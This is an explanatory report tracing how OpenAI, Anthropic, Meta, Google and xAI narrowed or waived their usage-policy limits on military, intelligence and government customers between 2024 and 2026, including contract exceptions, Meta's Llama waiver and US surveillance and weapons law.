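# How AI developers loosened their rules for military, intelligence and government customers, 2024 to 2026

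## Usage policies and what they barred before 2024

Companies that build large AI models decide for themselves, within the law, what customers may do with them. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama can draft a wedding speech or sort intelligence reports with the same software, so the developer cannot keep it out of military work just by leaving out a feature. Each company instead publishes a usage policy, a set of rules on what customers may not do. Until January 2024 OpenAI's policy ruled out "military and warfare", and some competitors had limits of their own on weapons, spying and policing. Over the next three years these companies narrowed the limits and sold models to US military and intelligence agencies. In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell into open dispute over whether a developer may refuse a military customer something that the law permits.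 (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.)

Almost nothing obliged developers to have these limits. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and looked at what governments asked of them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose their policies, and the voluntary commitments that the White House collected in 2023 include a promise to report appropriate and inappropriate uses. Neither requires a company to forbid any particular use or to enforce its own rules, so a developer that chose to ban military work in 2023 was free to drop the ban later.

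### Four places to set a limit

An analyst at a US military intelligence agency could upload phone location records that the agency bought from a data broker and ask a model to list everyone who attended a certain protest, with their home addresses. A developer that objects to this use can restrict it through its usage policy, the customer's contract, the model's training, or the safety stack (the technical safeguards around a deployed model).

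Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) forbade customers to "target or track a person's location, behavior, or communication without their consent", which fairly clearly covers the analyst's request. The model could still answer the request, and if Anthropic then discovered the use, it could send a warning, adjust the safety settings or suspend the account. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) similarly reserve a right to withhold access. The developer writes the policy alone and can change it at any time. It is hard to tell how often developers enforce their policies. Klyman reported that, of ten leading companies, three disclosed how they enforced their rules and two gave users a justification when they enforced them.

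A usage policy binds customers because their contract incorporates it. Meta's licence for its Llama 2 model makes compliance with the policy a condition of use. Thomson Reuters, the legal information and news company, has a copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* on its website labelled "Exhibit F", as an attachment to a private contract would be. Under such a contract, a request that the policy prohibits is a breach, and the developer can terminate the agreement or go to court.

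A contract can also permit what the policy forbids. This report calls such a term a government exception when it favours a named government customer. Klyman warned early that a weapons maker or surveillance firm might negotiate permissive terms in private while regulators and the public still believed that the published policy applied. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) openly reserved the option of special terms for some government customers. Both parties must normally agree to change a signed contract, so a customer cannot impose new terms partway through, and a stricter public policy may not change a deal the developer has already made.

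Developers also train the model itself to follow the policy. They show it examples of good answers and then reward the answers that human raters prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, until it tends to refuse requests that break the policy. The model would then refuse the analyst's search even if the contract allowed it. A government exception therefore has little effect unless the developer also supplies a model that will do the work. Only the developer can retrain a model that it keeps on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with the skill can train the refusals away.

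Refusals are also imprecise. A model might give the list to an analyst who described the protesters as concert-goers but refuse a city planner studying foot traffic. Klyman noted that Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models for mistaken refusals of harmless requests. A company can also train different models to different standards. In a statement on Amnesty International's website, OpenAI (2026) described behaviour standards for its commercial models, designed to prevent help with mass domestic surveillance and other harms. It listed its red lines for Pentagon work separately.

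In addition to a model's trained refusals, the operator can use classifiers, which are smaller programs that screen requests and answers, and monitoring that looks for patterns across many requests. A classifier might block the protest query before it reached the model. Monitoring might flag an account that uploads location files every week, even if each request looked innocent. Whoever runs the system controls these safeguards. The developer runs its own service, but a cloud company may run the model for its clients, and Klyman doubted that cloud companies had the expertise to enforce another company's stricter rules. Where a customer runs the model on its own machines, Klyman judged strict enforcement close to impossible.

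### Google, Project Maven and the pledges of 2018

The best-known limit on military AI before chatbots resulted from a staff revolt at Google. In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence, starting with software that interprets images. In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping to develop AI for the project to analyse drone footage (Fortune, 2018).

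More than 3,100 Google employees had signed a protest letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, when The New York Times reported on it that April. The newspaper noted that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," the employees wrote. They wanted Google to withdraw from Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The number of opponents soon passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Gizmodo reported in mid-May that about a dozen employees had resigned, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of dozens.

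Google gave way on the contract and partly on the policy. At the start of June it confirmed that it would not renew the drone footage work, and days later, on 7 June, it announced its principles, a sequence set out in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Under the title *AI at Google: our principles*, Google named four categories of AI that it would not design or deploy:

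- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, with a proviso that Google could accept a material risk of harm where the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and anything else with the main purpose or use of causing injury to people or helping "directly" to cause it;
- surveillance tools that collect or exploit information in breach of "internationally accepted norms";
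- AI with a purpose that conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

The list fell short of what the letter had asked for. Google said in the same document that it would keep working with governments and the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. It is unclear whether the list would have excluded Maven. The purpose of software that labels objects in drone video is not to injure people, and whether it "directly" facilitates a strike depends on how many steps lie between the label and the missile. The surveillance category depended on international norms that Google did not define. Still, the list was a public commitment on weapons, and it stayed in force until Google revised it in February 2025.

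The pledge also differed from a usage policy because it restricted what Google itself would build or deploy, not what its customers could do. Nobody outside the company could hold Google to the pledge as a party to a contract could, but in 2018 its own employees could.

### The rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic in 2023

Chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022, and by 2023 their developers had written rules for customers. OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", listing "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. A separate entry barred high-risk government decision-making, including law enforcement, criminal justice, migration and asylum. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a study in which language models played the governments of rival nations, reproduces these rules in an appendix.

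The more natural reading of OpenAI's military ban is that it counted all military use as high-risk, though one could argue that it covered only military activity with a high risk of physical harm, which would leave an army payroll office free to use ChatGPT. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, published in January 2024, treated it as a blanket ban that would seemingly rule out any official use by the Defense Department. OpenAI did little to settle the question, and when The Intercept asked in 2023 whether it would enforce the ban, the company would not say. The outlet's review of custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform also suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. The ban was clear enough to deter a formal Pentagon contract, but there is little sign that OpenAI enforced it against informal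 use.

The war-game study had GPT-4 choose between peace talks and nuclear strikes, but concluded that a simulation with no real-world deployment did not seem to break any developer's policy. It used research access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic had approved.

Meta's ban had the widest wording. Its *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, released with the model in July 2023, prohibited activities with a risk of death or bodily harm, including uses related to "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", materials covered by US arms export rules, and "guns and illegal weapons (including weapon development)". By naming espionage, Meta barred intelligence agencies as well as armed forces. But Meta had the least control over its users, because it let people download the weights. An army that ran Llama 2 on its own computers would have broken the licence, but Meta could not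 have cut off its access or checked its usage logs. The ban worked, if at all, on organisations that cared about complying with a licence, as large defence contractors generally do.

Anthropic, by contrast, had no general military ban in its 2023 rules. The policy that took effect on 15 September 2023 restricted specific activities. Customers could not use Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons" or other systems meant to harm or kill people. A clause for businesses forbade "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals", "battlefield management applications" and predictive policing. It also barred all law enforcement uses except back-office work and some data analysis, such as the search for missing persons, by US agencies. A defence ministry could thus have used Claude to summarise procurement rules but not to manage a battle, and the policy ruled out much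 of an intelligence service's daily work.

These three companies were stricter on weapons than most AI developers. Only six of the 30 developers in Klyman's comparison explicitly prohibited weapons-related content: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. Google was not among them, despite its pledge about its own projects. It did forbid customers to track or monitor people without consent.

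xAI, the company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that makes the Grok chatbot, had no military ban from January 2025 at the latest. The policy that xAI (2025) put into effect that month told customers they were free to use the service as they saw fit, provided they obeyed the law, did no harm and respected its guardrails. It prohibited "critically harming" human life and developing weapons of mass destruction, but did not mention conventional weapons or armed forces. "Espionage, spying" did appear, as an example of illegal activity, which leaves open whether an agency that spies with legal authority would break the rule. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) for consumers had no military ban either, though they did prohibit high-stakes automated decisions affecting a person's safety. The version of August 2026, which SpaceXSI (2026) issued under the business's new name, still has none. xAI therefore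 had much less to give up than its rivals when the Pentagon came asking.

### What US law already required

A developer's ban on a use matters most where the law allows that use. Later Pentagon contracts cite a few US rules on weapons and surveillance, and these rules allow more than many readers would expect.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, even those that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Most new weapons of that type need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military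 need. The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the US government called it a flexible term and said that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A commander's decision about where and when to release a weapon may satisfy the requirement even if nobody approves each target. Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

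U.S. surveillance rules come from several sources. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a person's historical location records from a phone company. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires an order from a special court for intelligence wiretaps inside the country. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order for each person, and this collection includes messages from Americans who write to them. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection that FISA does not cover. It requires agencies to follow procedures approved by the attorney general when handling information about Americans, but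 a president can amend the order alone.

None of these rules stops an agency from buying data on the open market. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it bought phone location data, some of it from devices in the United States, and that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for a purchase. On that reading, the analyst needed no warrant to get the protest file. But Pentagon procedures under the executive order forbid collecting information on Americans solely to monitor constitutionally protected activity, so whether the search was lawful would depend on whether the agency had another purpose, such as finding a foreign agent in the crowd. Anthropic's 2023 policy made no exception for such a purpose.

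## OpenAI drops its ban on military and warfare uses, January 2024

OpenAI was the first of the large developers to loosen its rules on military work. On 10 January 2024 it published a rewritten usage policy that omitted the words "military and warfare". The chatbot safety research paper *Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (2024) reproduces the old clause on physical harm, and a later one, *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reproduces the rules that replaced it.

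| Subject | Prohibited before the rewrite | Prohibited after it |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" | No separate rule |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Injury and damage | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm" | "injure others or destroy property" |
| Critical infrastructure | "Management or operation" of energy, transport and water systems | Automated decisions that affect a person's rights or well-being |

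OpenAI slightly widened its ban on weapons, which now covered using them as well as developing them. But it no longer excluded militaries as a group, so an army could now use ChatGPT for anything that the rules allowed everyone else to do.

The new text also prohibited "unauthorized activities" that violate the security of a computer system, but it did not specify whose permission counts. A military unit that breaks into an enemy network has its own government's permission but not the network owner's.

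### Logistics, intelligence and targeting

Suppose a programmer in an army supply office wants ChatGPT to write code that tracks spare parts for trucks. The old policy, as usually read, prohibited this because the office belongs to the military, but the new policy permits it. Code that schedules deliveries of artillery shells is a harder case. The schedule itself injures nobody, but the guns cannot fire without it, and the policy does not make clear whether writing the code counts as helping to use a weapon. OpenAI later made it fairly clear that ordinary logistics work is allowed. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an unnamed OpenAI official called military logisticians a natural audience for the product and suggested that they use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

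Under OpenAI's old ban, an analyst at a military agency could not use its models to summarize fifty reports on a foreign militia. It was less clear whether the ban covered an analyst at a civilian agency such as the CIA, because OpenAI, unlike Meta, did not list espionage among its prohibited uses. The ban seemed to cover military intelligence agencies, but OpenAI would not answer questions about one such agency's use of ChatGPT, according to The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023).

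After the rewrite the summary looked permissible, and The Information listed helping analysts interpret data among the military uses now allowed. But a lot depends on the summary's purpose, because briefing a diplomat harms nobody, while finding the house where the militia's commander sleeps may be the first step of an air strike. OpenAI also told reporters that its policy did not allow "communications surveillance". That would seem to stop the analyst from using the model to sift intercepted phone calls, but perhaps not from using it to summarise a colleague's report on those calls.

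The new policy still ruled out targeting. If a planner asks the model to rank ten buildings for bombing, the ranking is part of using a weapon, and its purpose is to destroy property and probably to injure people. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the prohibitions on weapons, injury and destruction applied to the military too. OpenAI trained the consumer version of ChatGPT along the same lines, and it refused when The Intercept (2026) asked it to prioritise targets for drone strikes. The policy is less clear about software that merges drone video and radar into a map of vehicles, from which an officer then picks targets. Google's 2018 pledge had left the same doubt about Project Maven.

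### How the change became known

OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped the ban. It wrote in the policy's changelog that it had updated the rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", and that entry is unchanged in the current version. The rewrite did reorganise the policy, separating the rules for all users from those for people who build products on OpenAI's models or offer custom chatbots in its store. The deletion was easy to miss, even for someone looking for changes. Bai (2024) covered the new policy in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. Bai described the rules for all users as the existing restrictions, rephrased and with added examples, and did not mention the military.

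The Intercept reported the change on Friday 12 January. Felix first said OpenAI had made it because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots, and the company wanted principles that people could easily remember and apply, such as "Don't harm others". Felix declined to say whether that principle covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited a plan to build cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

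OpenAI's main explanation soon became that the old policy had left unclear whether the word "military" ruled out beneficial projects such as the one with DARPA. In a statement to Engadget, reported by 14 January in *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*, it said the update was meant to settle that question and let it discuss such projects. On 16 January Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) quotes her calling the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and says she mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. A spokesperson told CNBC, in a report that NBC San Diego carried, that the goal was to provide clarity and allow the military uses OpenAI agreed with.

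The two explanations are compatible, since a rewrite can make rules easier to read and also remove one of them. But anyone who read only the changelog would have thought the substance was unchanged. The Washington Times (2024) was blunter than OpenAI, reporting that the company had rewritten its rules so that its work with the Defense Department could proceed.

That work had been public since August 2023, when DARPA (2023) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as collaborators in its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that automatically find and fix software flaws. OpenAI had therefore agreed to help a Pentagon agency five months before it changed a policy that was usually read as forbidding military use. This supports the company's complaint that the ban was awkward, but it also suggests that the ban had not blocked the project OpenAI cited most.

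### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies technology and war, gave the most detailed criticism in The Intercept's story. She thought the move from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI free to support the systems around a weapon as long as it did not help develop the weapon itself. She considered it disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform while denying any involvement with weapons, because command and control systems are part of what makes a weapon work.

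If Suchman is right, a rule about weapons cannot replace a rule about armed forces. But it is unclear where her argument stops. An army also needs payroll clerks and hospitals to fight for long, and few people think that a chatbot that helps a military nurse with paperwork contributes to a bombing. A developer could draw a line based on how close a task comes to an attack. OpenAI did not write such a rule in 2024, so it remained unclear whether its policy allowed the shell-delivery schedule.

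Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, objected to the timing, citing the use of AI systems in the targeting of civilians in Gaza. She did not say that OpenAI's models were involved. She also found the remaining language vague and wondered how OpenAI would enforce it. Felix's refusal to say whether "harm" covered all military use gives some support to her criticism of the language.

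The third critic, Heidy Khlaaf, was then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits and had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use. She argued that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, and that using models that invent facts would make military operations less precise and kill more civilians. The first claim seems overstated, since OpenAI still prohibited weapons development even when it was lawful. The second applies well to intelligence summaries, where an invented detail could reach a commander without anyone breaking the weapons rule. In November 2023, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, had also raised doubts, saying that most commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles, although it had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI.

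OpenAI replied that the old ban also prohibited work that most people would welcome, and it is hard to object to repairing open-source software that hospitals and power companies rely on. But an exception for defensive cybersecurity and health care would have allowed every example the company gave that week, and none of its statements explained why it removed the whole ban instead. Perhaps OpenAI did not want to amend a list of exceptions for each new project. Without the ban, outsiders could no longer tell from the policy which military projects the company would accept.

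The ban may also have restricted less military use than its wording suggested. In March 2026 WIRED, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models in 2023 through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. According to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the US government in 2023 under Microsoft's own terms, but did not confirm when the Pentagon got access. Suchman and Myers West had both pointed to the Microsoft partnership in January 2024.

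### Later wording, October 2024 to November 2026

On 24 October 2024, OpenAI published its first detailed statement of what it would do for national security agencies. The White House issued a memorandum on the subject the same day. OpenAI (2024) named logistics, translation and summarisation as possible uses, which settled the supply-office case and part of the intelligence one. It also described a formal review in which OpenAI's product policy and national security teams check each proposed use against the usage policy and a set of values. These values are too general to settle many cases. "Safety", for example, includes protecting people from harm, which both a pacifist and a maker of air defences could claim to do. The statement repeated that OpenAI's policies prohibited harming people, destroying property and developing weapons. In December, OpenAI and the defence company Anduril announced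 a partnership on defences against drones, as Information Age reported.

After a small legal update in January 2025, OpenAI rewrote the policy again on 29 October 2025. The new version prohibited the "development, procurement, or use" of weapons, explicitly including conventional ones. It also barred use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in several areas, including national security and law enforcement. OpenAI replaced the general sentence against harming others with narrower prohibitions, such as those on "terrorism or violence" and destroying another's property. It is unclear whether OpenAI counted lawful combat as violence.

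Parts of this were stricter than the January 2024 text. The prohibited uses now included buying weapons, and an army supply office apparently needed OpenAI's permission even to track spare parts. But the approval clause made the public policy less informative, because readers could not tell from it what OpenAI would approve. The weapons ban had no approval clause, so as written it still applied to approved military customers unless a contract provided otherwise.

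OpenAI explained its criteria in July 2026, some months after it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced a set of principles, which the company had drawn up with the help of David Kris, a national security expert. In the principles OpenAI ruled out support for:

- mass domestic surveillance;
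- high-stakes decisions, such as whether to use force, unless people exercise "appropriate human judgment" and answer for the outcome;
- attempts to get around the law or official oversight.

The document does not exclude offensive military operations, and it calls targeting "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate substantial parts of the targeting process require "heightened scrutiny". People do not have to decide on every action the system takes, but they must make informed decisions about the conditions of its use, such as the type of target, the area and the duration. This requirement is close to the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

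The current usage policy, in force since 20 November 2026, incorporates these principles. It extends the approval requirement to law enforcement and keeps the 2025 weapons ban word for word. It states that OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to "certain restrictions" case by case, but that all customers must follow the rules on surveillance and human judgment. The policy does not specify which restrictions OpenAI can lift. Permissions in existing contracts remain valid after the update, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

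In January 2024, OpenAI's spokesperson said that the weapons rule also applied to the military. A military customer can now seek the company's approval to ask for a ranking of buildings to bomb, though an ordinary customer who asks for one still breaks the rule.

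## Anthropic, Meta and Google change their rules, June 2024 to February 2025

OpenAI had changed its rule for every customer at once. Anthropic and Meta kept their public restrictions but exempted particular governments, Anthropic through contracts from June 2024 and Meta through a public waiver that November. Google's 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance covered its own projects, so there were no customers to exempt from them. It withdrew the pledges altogether in February 2025.

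### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic's rules of September 2023 made no provision for special government terms. The version that took effect on 6 June 2024 added one, and its wording is unchanged in the current usage policy. It lets Anthropic agree different restrictions with some government agencies, fitted to each agency's "public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that those restrictions, together with its safeguards, do enough to reduce the harms that the policy is meant to prevent. On a natural reading, an agency needs legal authority for what it wants to do, and Anthropic alone decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

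Later that month Anthropic said it had put Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Amazon's cloud marketplace for US intelligence agencies and on GovCloud, Amazon's separate service for government work. It had also used the clause to write contractual exceptions that allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use its models for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it. The rest of the policy still applied to these agencies, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations.

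The agencies needed an exception because Anthropic forbade everyone to track "a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Such tracking is a core part of intelligence work. If an agency had lawfully intercepted messages between two foreign officers, an analyst who asked Claude to summarise them would probably have broken the rule, since the officers had not consented.

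Anthropic said it made the exception because governments have missions and legal powers that other users lack. This reasoning seems right but limited. A stalker and an intelligence service may ask a model for the same thing, but the service answers to courts and legislators. The exception therefore protects people only as well as the law that authorises the analysis, and US law leaves much unsettled. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, believes it can buy Americans' phone location data without a warrant.

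The analyst who wants the names and addresses of everyone at a protest could not use the exception to monitor the protesters, because that is not foreign intelligence. It is less clear whether the exception would cover a search for a foreign agent in the crowd. Executive Order 12333 defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions and activities of foreign governments, organisations and people, so the search could qualify even though nearly everyone in the file is American. Anthropic's help page on the exceptions lists domestic surveillance as still forbidden, but gives no definition that would settle this case.

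Military warning raises a similar problem. An analyst might use Claude to notice that tanks are gathering near a border, which is the kind of warning Anthropic had in mind. Once fighting starts, gunners can use the same analysis to locate the tanks. The public policy bans "battlefield management", and Anthropic said its weapons restrictions still held, so the gunners' use is presumably banned. But the analyst's request may look the same in both cases, because the uses differ in what the agency does with the answer.

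Anthropic's 2023 rules barred customers from designing, marketing, helping to distribute or using weapons. The June 2024 version covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing them, but left out use. Anthropic nevertheless said in its announcement that the restriction on using weapons remained. It may have thought that a general ban on facilitating violence covered use, or the omission may have been a slip. The current policy closes this gap by forbidding customers to develop or operate software for running weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". Anthropic's public rule on weapons is now considerably more detailed than it was before the exceptions began.

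At first Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at "AI Safety Level 2", a level on the scale it uses to match safeguards to how dangerous a model could be. This limit appeared only in the announcement, not in the usage policy clause, so Anthropic could extend the exceptions to more capable models without changing the policy.

Most government customers got no exception, as far as the public documents show. Anthropic's terms require agencies that buy Claude through Carahsoft, a government software reseller, to comply with the ordinary usage policy and cooperate with reasonable requests to verify how they use the service. Police forces and federal investigators also stayed under tight limits. In its August *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic reworded its section on law enforcement but said it had not changed what it allowed. A month later, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good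 AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a Semafor report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by the policy and that the Trump administration was annoyed.

### Why outsiders cannot list Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic was more open about its change than OpenAI had been. It announced the exceptions, described one of them and named several things they did not cover. Its *Safeguards* index, a list of help pages, still includes an entry called "Exceptions to our Usage Policy". But *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, Anthropic's summary of the 2024 revision for ordinary customers, did not mention the government clause, though it did mention added detail on who the policy covers, new requirements for high-risk uses and new disclosure rules.

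These documents do not show which agencies have exceptions or what each exception permits. The clause does not require Anthropic to publish the contracts, name the customers or announce new ones. The help page also gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what the company may allow, so there may be other exceptions that the page does not describe.

Confidentiality terms may add to the difficulty. Anthropic's standard commercial terms of January 2024, which are for businesses, barred both the company and the customer from making public statements about the customer's use of the service without the other's permission. If the government contracts contain a similar term, an agency could stop Anthropic from disclosing an exception even if the company wanted to. Intelligence agencies also have their own secrecy rules.

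The fullest description so far is in Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed in March 2026 after the Pentagon had moved to exclude the company. It refers to a "government-specific addendum" to the usage policy that permits customers to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, which matches the 2024 announcement. The complaint goes further than the announcement, saying that Anthropic does not place the same restrictions on the military as on civilians, and that Claude Gov, its version for national security customers, is less likely to refuse requests about classified documents, military operations and threat analysis. It also lists software engineering for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's defence applications.

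In June 2024 Anthropic had said that its ban on malicious cyber operations still applied to the exempted agencies. The two statements are compatible if the company does not regard a lawful military operation as malicious. Still, few readers of the 2024 announcement would have expected Claude to help with offensive hacking. Anthropic wrote the complaint to show a judge how much it had done for the Pentagon, so it had a reason to stress its flexibility. Anthropic has described the addendum but has not published the text, which would settle the matter.

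Klyman had warned that private terms could mislead people who relied on the published policy. Anthropic's announcement partly addresses that concern, because the public now knows that some customers have different rules. Anthropic also promised in 2024 to evaluate its partnerships and their effects regularly, but it did not promise to publish the results. Outsiders therefore have to trust both its decision to grant each exception and its later review of that decision.

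### Meta's waiver of November 2024

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, despite the company's ban on military use. Dawn also ran the story, as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). Six researchers from three institutions had described the tool, ChatBIT, in a paper that June. Two of the institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

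The team had started with a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and trained it further on military dialogue to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. They reported that it beat some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put it into service. Reuters found a second paper, by two researchers at a Chinese state aviation company, about using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air.

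Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke the company's policy. Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much, since they had added only 100,000 dialogue records, while developers train such models on trillions of tokens (fragments of text). A Meta spokesperson called the role of a "single, and outdated" American model irrelevant, given how much China was already spending on AI.

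The following Monday, 4 November, Meta opened Llama to the American military. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on "defense and national security applications" and to the private companies that support them. He named fourteen partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen. According to NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024), Meta also made Llama available to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States in the Five Eyes alliance.

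Meta left its licence unchanged. Deccan Herald, an Indian newspaper, described the decision as an exception to the acceptable use policy, which still forbade military use by everyone else. Clegg's post mentioned neither the ban nor an exception to it, so a reader who did not know the licence would have taken the post for news about partnerships.

Unlike Anthropic in June, Clegg also gave no list of things that the exempted customers must not do. He left the limits to the customer, writing that countries using AI for national security are responsible for deploying it ethically and in line with international law. He cited a political declaration on military AI that the United States and many allies had endorsed. In one of his examples, Oracle was using Llama to process aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. In another, Scale AI, a company that prepares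 data and software for AI systems, was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which can come very close to choosing targets.

Meta must have been preparing the waiver for some time before Reuters reported on the Chinese papers. Lining up fourteen partners takes longer than a weekend, and Clegg wrote that Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its internal AI platform. The Reuters story may well have influenced the timing of the waiver, which Gizmodo mocked as a display of patriotism after an embarrassing week.

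Meta's reasons were partly patriotic and partly about competition. Clegg argued that the world would probably settle on one open standard for AI models, as it had with the Linux operating system, and that the standard should be American rather than Chinese. The business journalist Meyer (2024) argued in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* that the contest over open models mattered as much to Meta as defence did. If Llama became the standard, both Meta and the United States would benefit, and the Pentagon's approval would reassure other cautious buyers. However, Clegg's argument is for spreading Llama widely, and it is not obvious why that requires using it to plan military operations.

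Meta's use of the term "open source" is contested. Under the usual definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a licence cannot exclude a field of activity, so a model with a military ban does not qualify. A waiver for selected governments does not change this, because the ban still applies to everyone else.

### Enforcing a licence on published weights

The Chinese papers show why Meta's ban was weak. Because Meta had published the weights, it could not monitor how the ChatBIT team used them or cut off access, and the team could retrain the model as it liked.

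Meta's only remaining way to enforce the licence is through the law. A user who breaks the licence loses the right to use the model, and Meta could sue, but it would first have to find out about the breach. The ChatBIT researchers had published their work, and an army that kept quiet would probably have escaped notice. Meta would also need a court with jurisdiction over the user, and no American court can make a Chinese military academy delete a file. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, reached a similar conclusion in a commentary on ChatBIT. It said that the Llama 3 policy prohibits military applications, but that once Meta has released a model, others can modify it for purposes the company never intended.

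In practice, the ban held back Lockheed Martin but not the PLA's researchers. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Reuters that he saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar". If he is right, the ban mainly kept Llama from the armed forces that Meta was willing to help. This is probably the best argument for the waiver, though Meta hardly made it.

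The argument is a reason not to leave American contractors worse off than Chinese researchers, but it does not help decide which military uses Meta should permit. A critic of open models could also use the same facts to argue against publishing weights at all.

Meta's statements that week were also in tension, since it played down Llama's value to China's military while promoting its value to the US military. Part of the explanation is that the Chinese team had used a small model from 2023, while Meta was offering its partners newer ones. But the newer models were also available on the internet.

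The waiver is hard to police for the same reason as the ban. Meta cannot check whether an exempted contractor uses the model only for planning and maintenance or also to rank targets. If Meta ended the waiver, the contractors would probably comply, but a copy on a classified network would keep working.

### The extension to allied states

In September 2025 Meta extended its exemption to the governments of France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea, and to NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Joel Kaplan, by then Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the change in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). The US government had approved Llama for federal agencies the day before, according to The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper.

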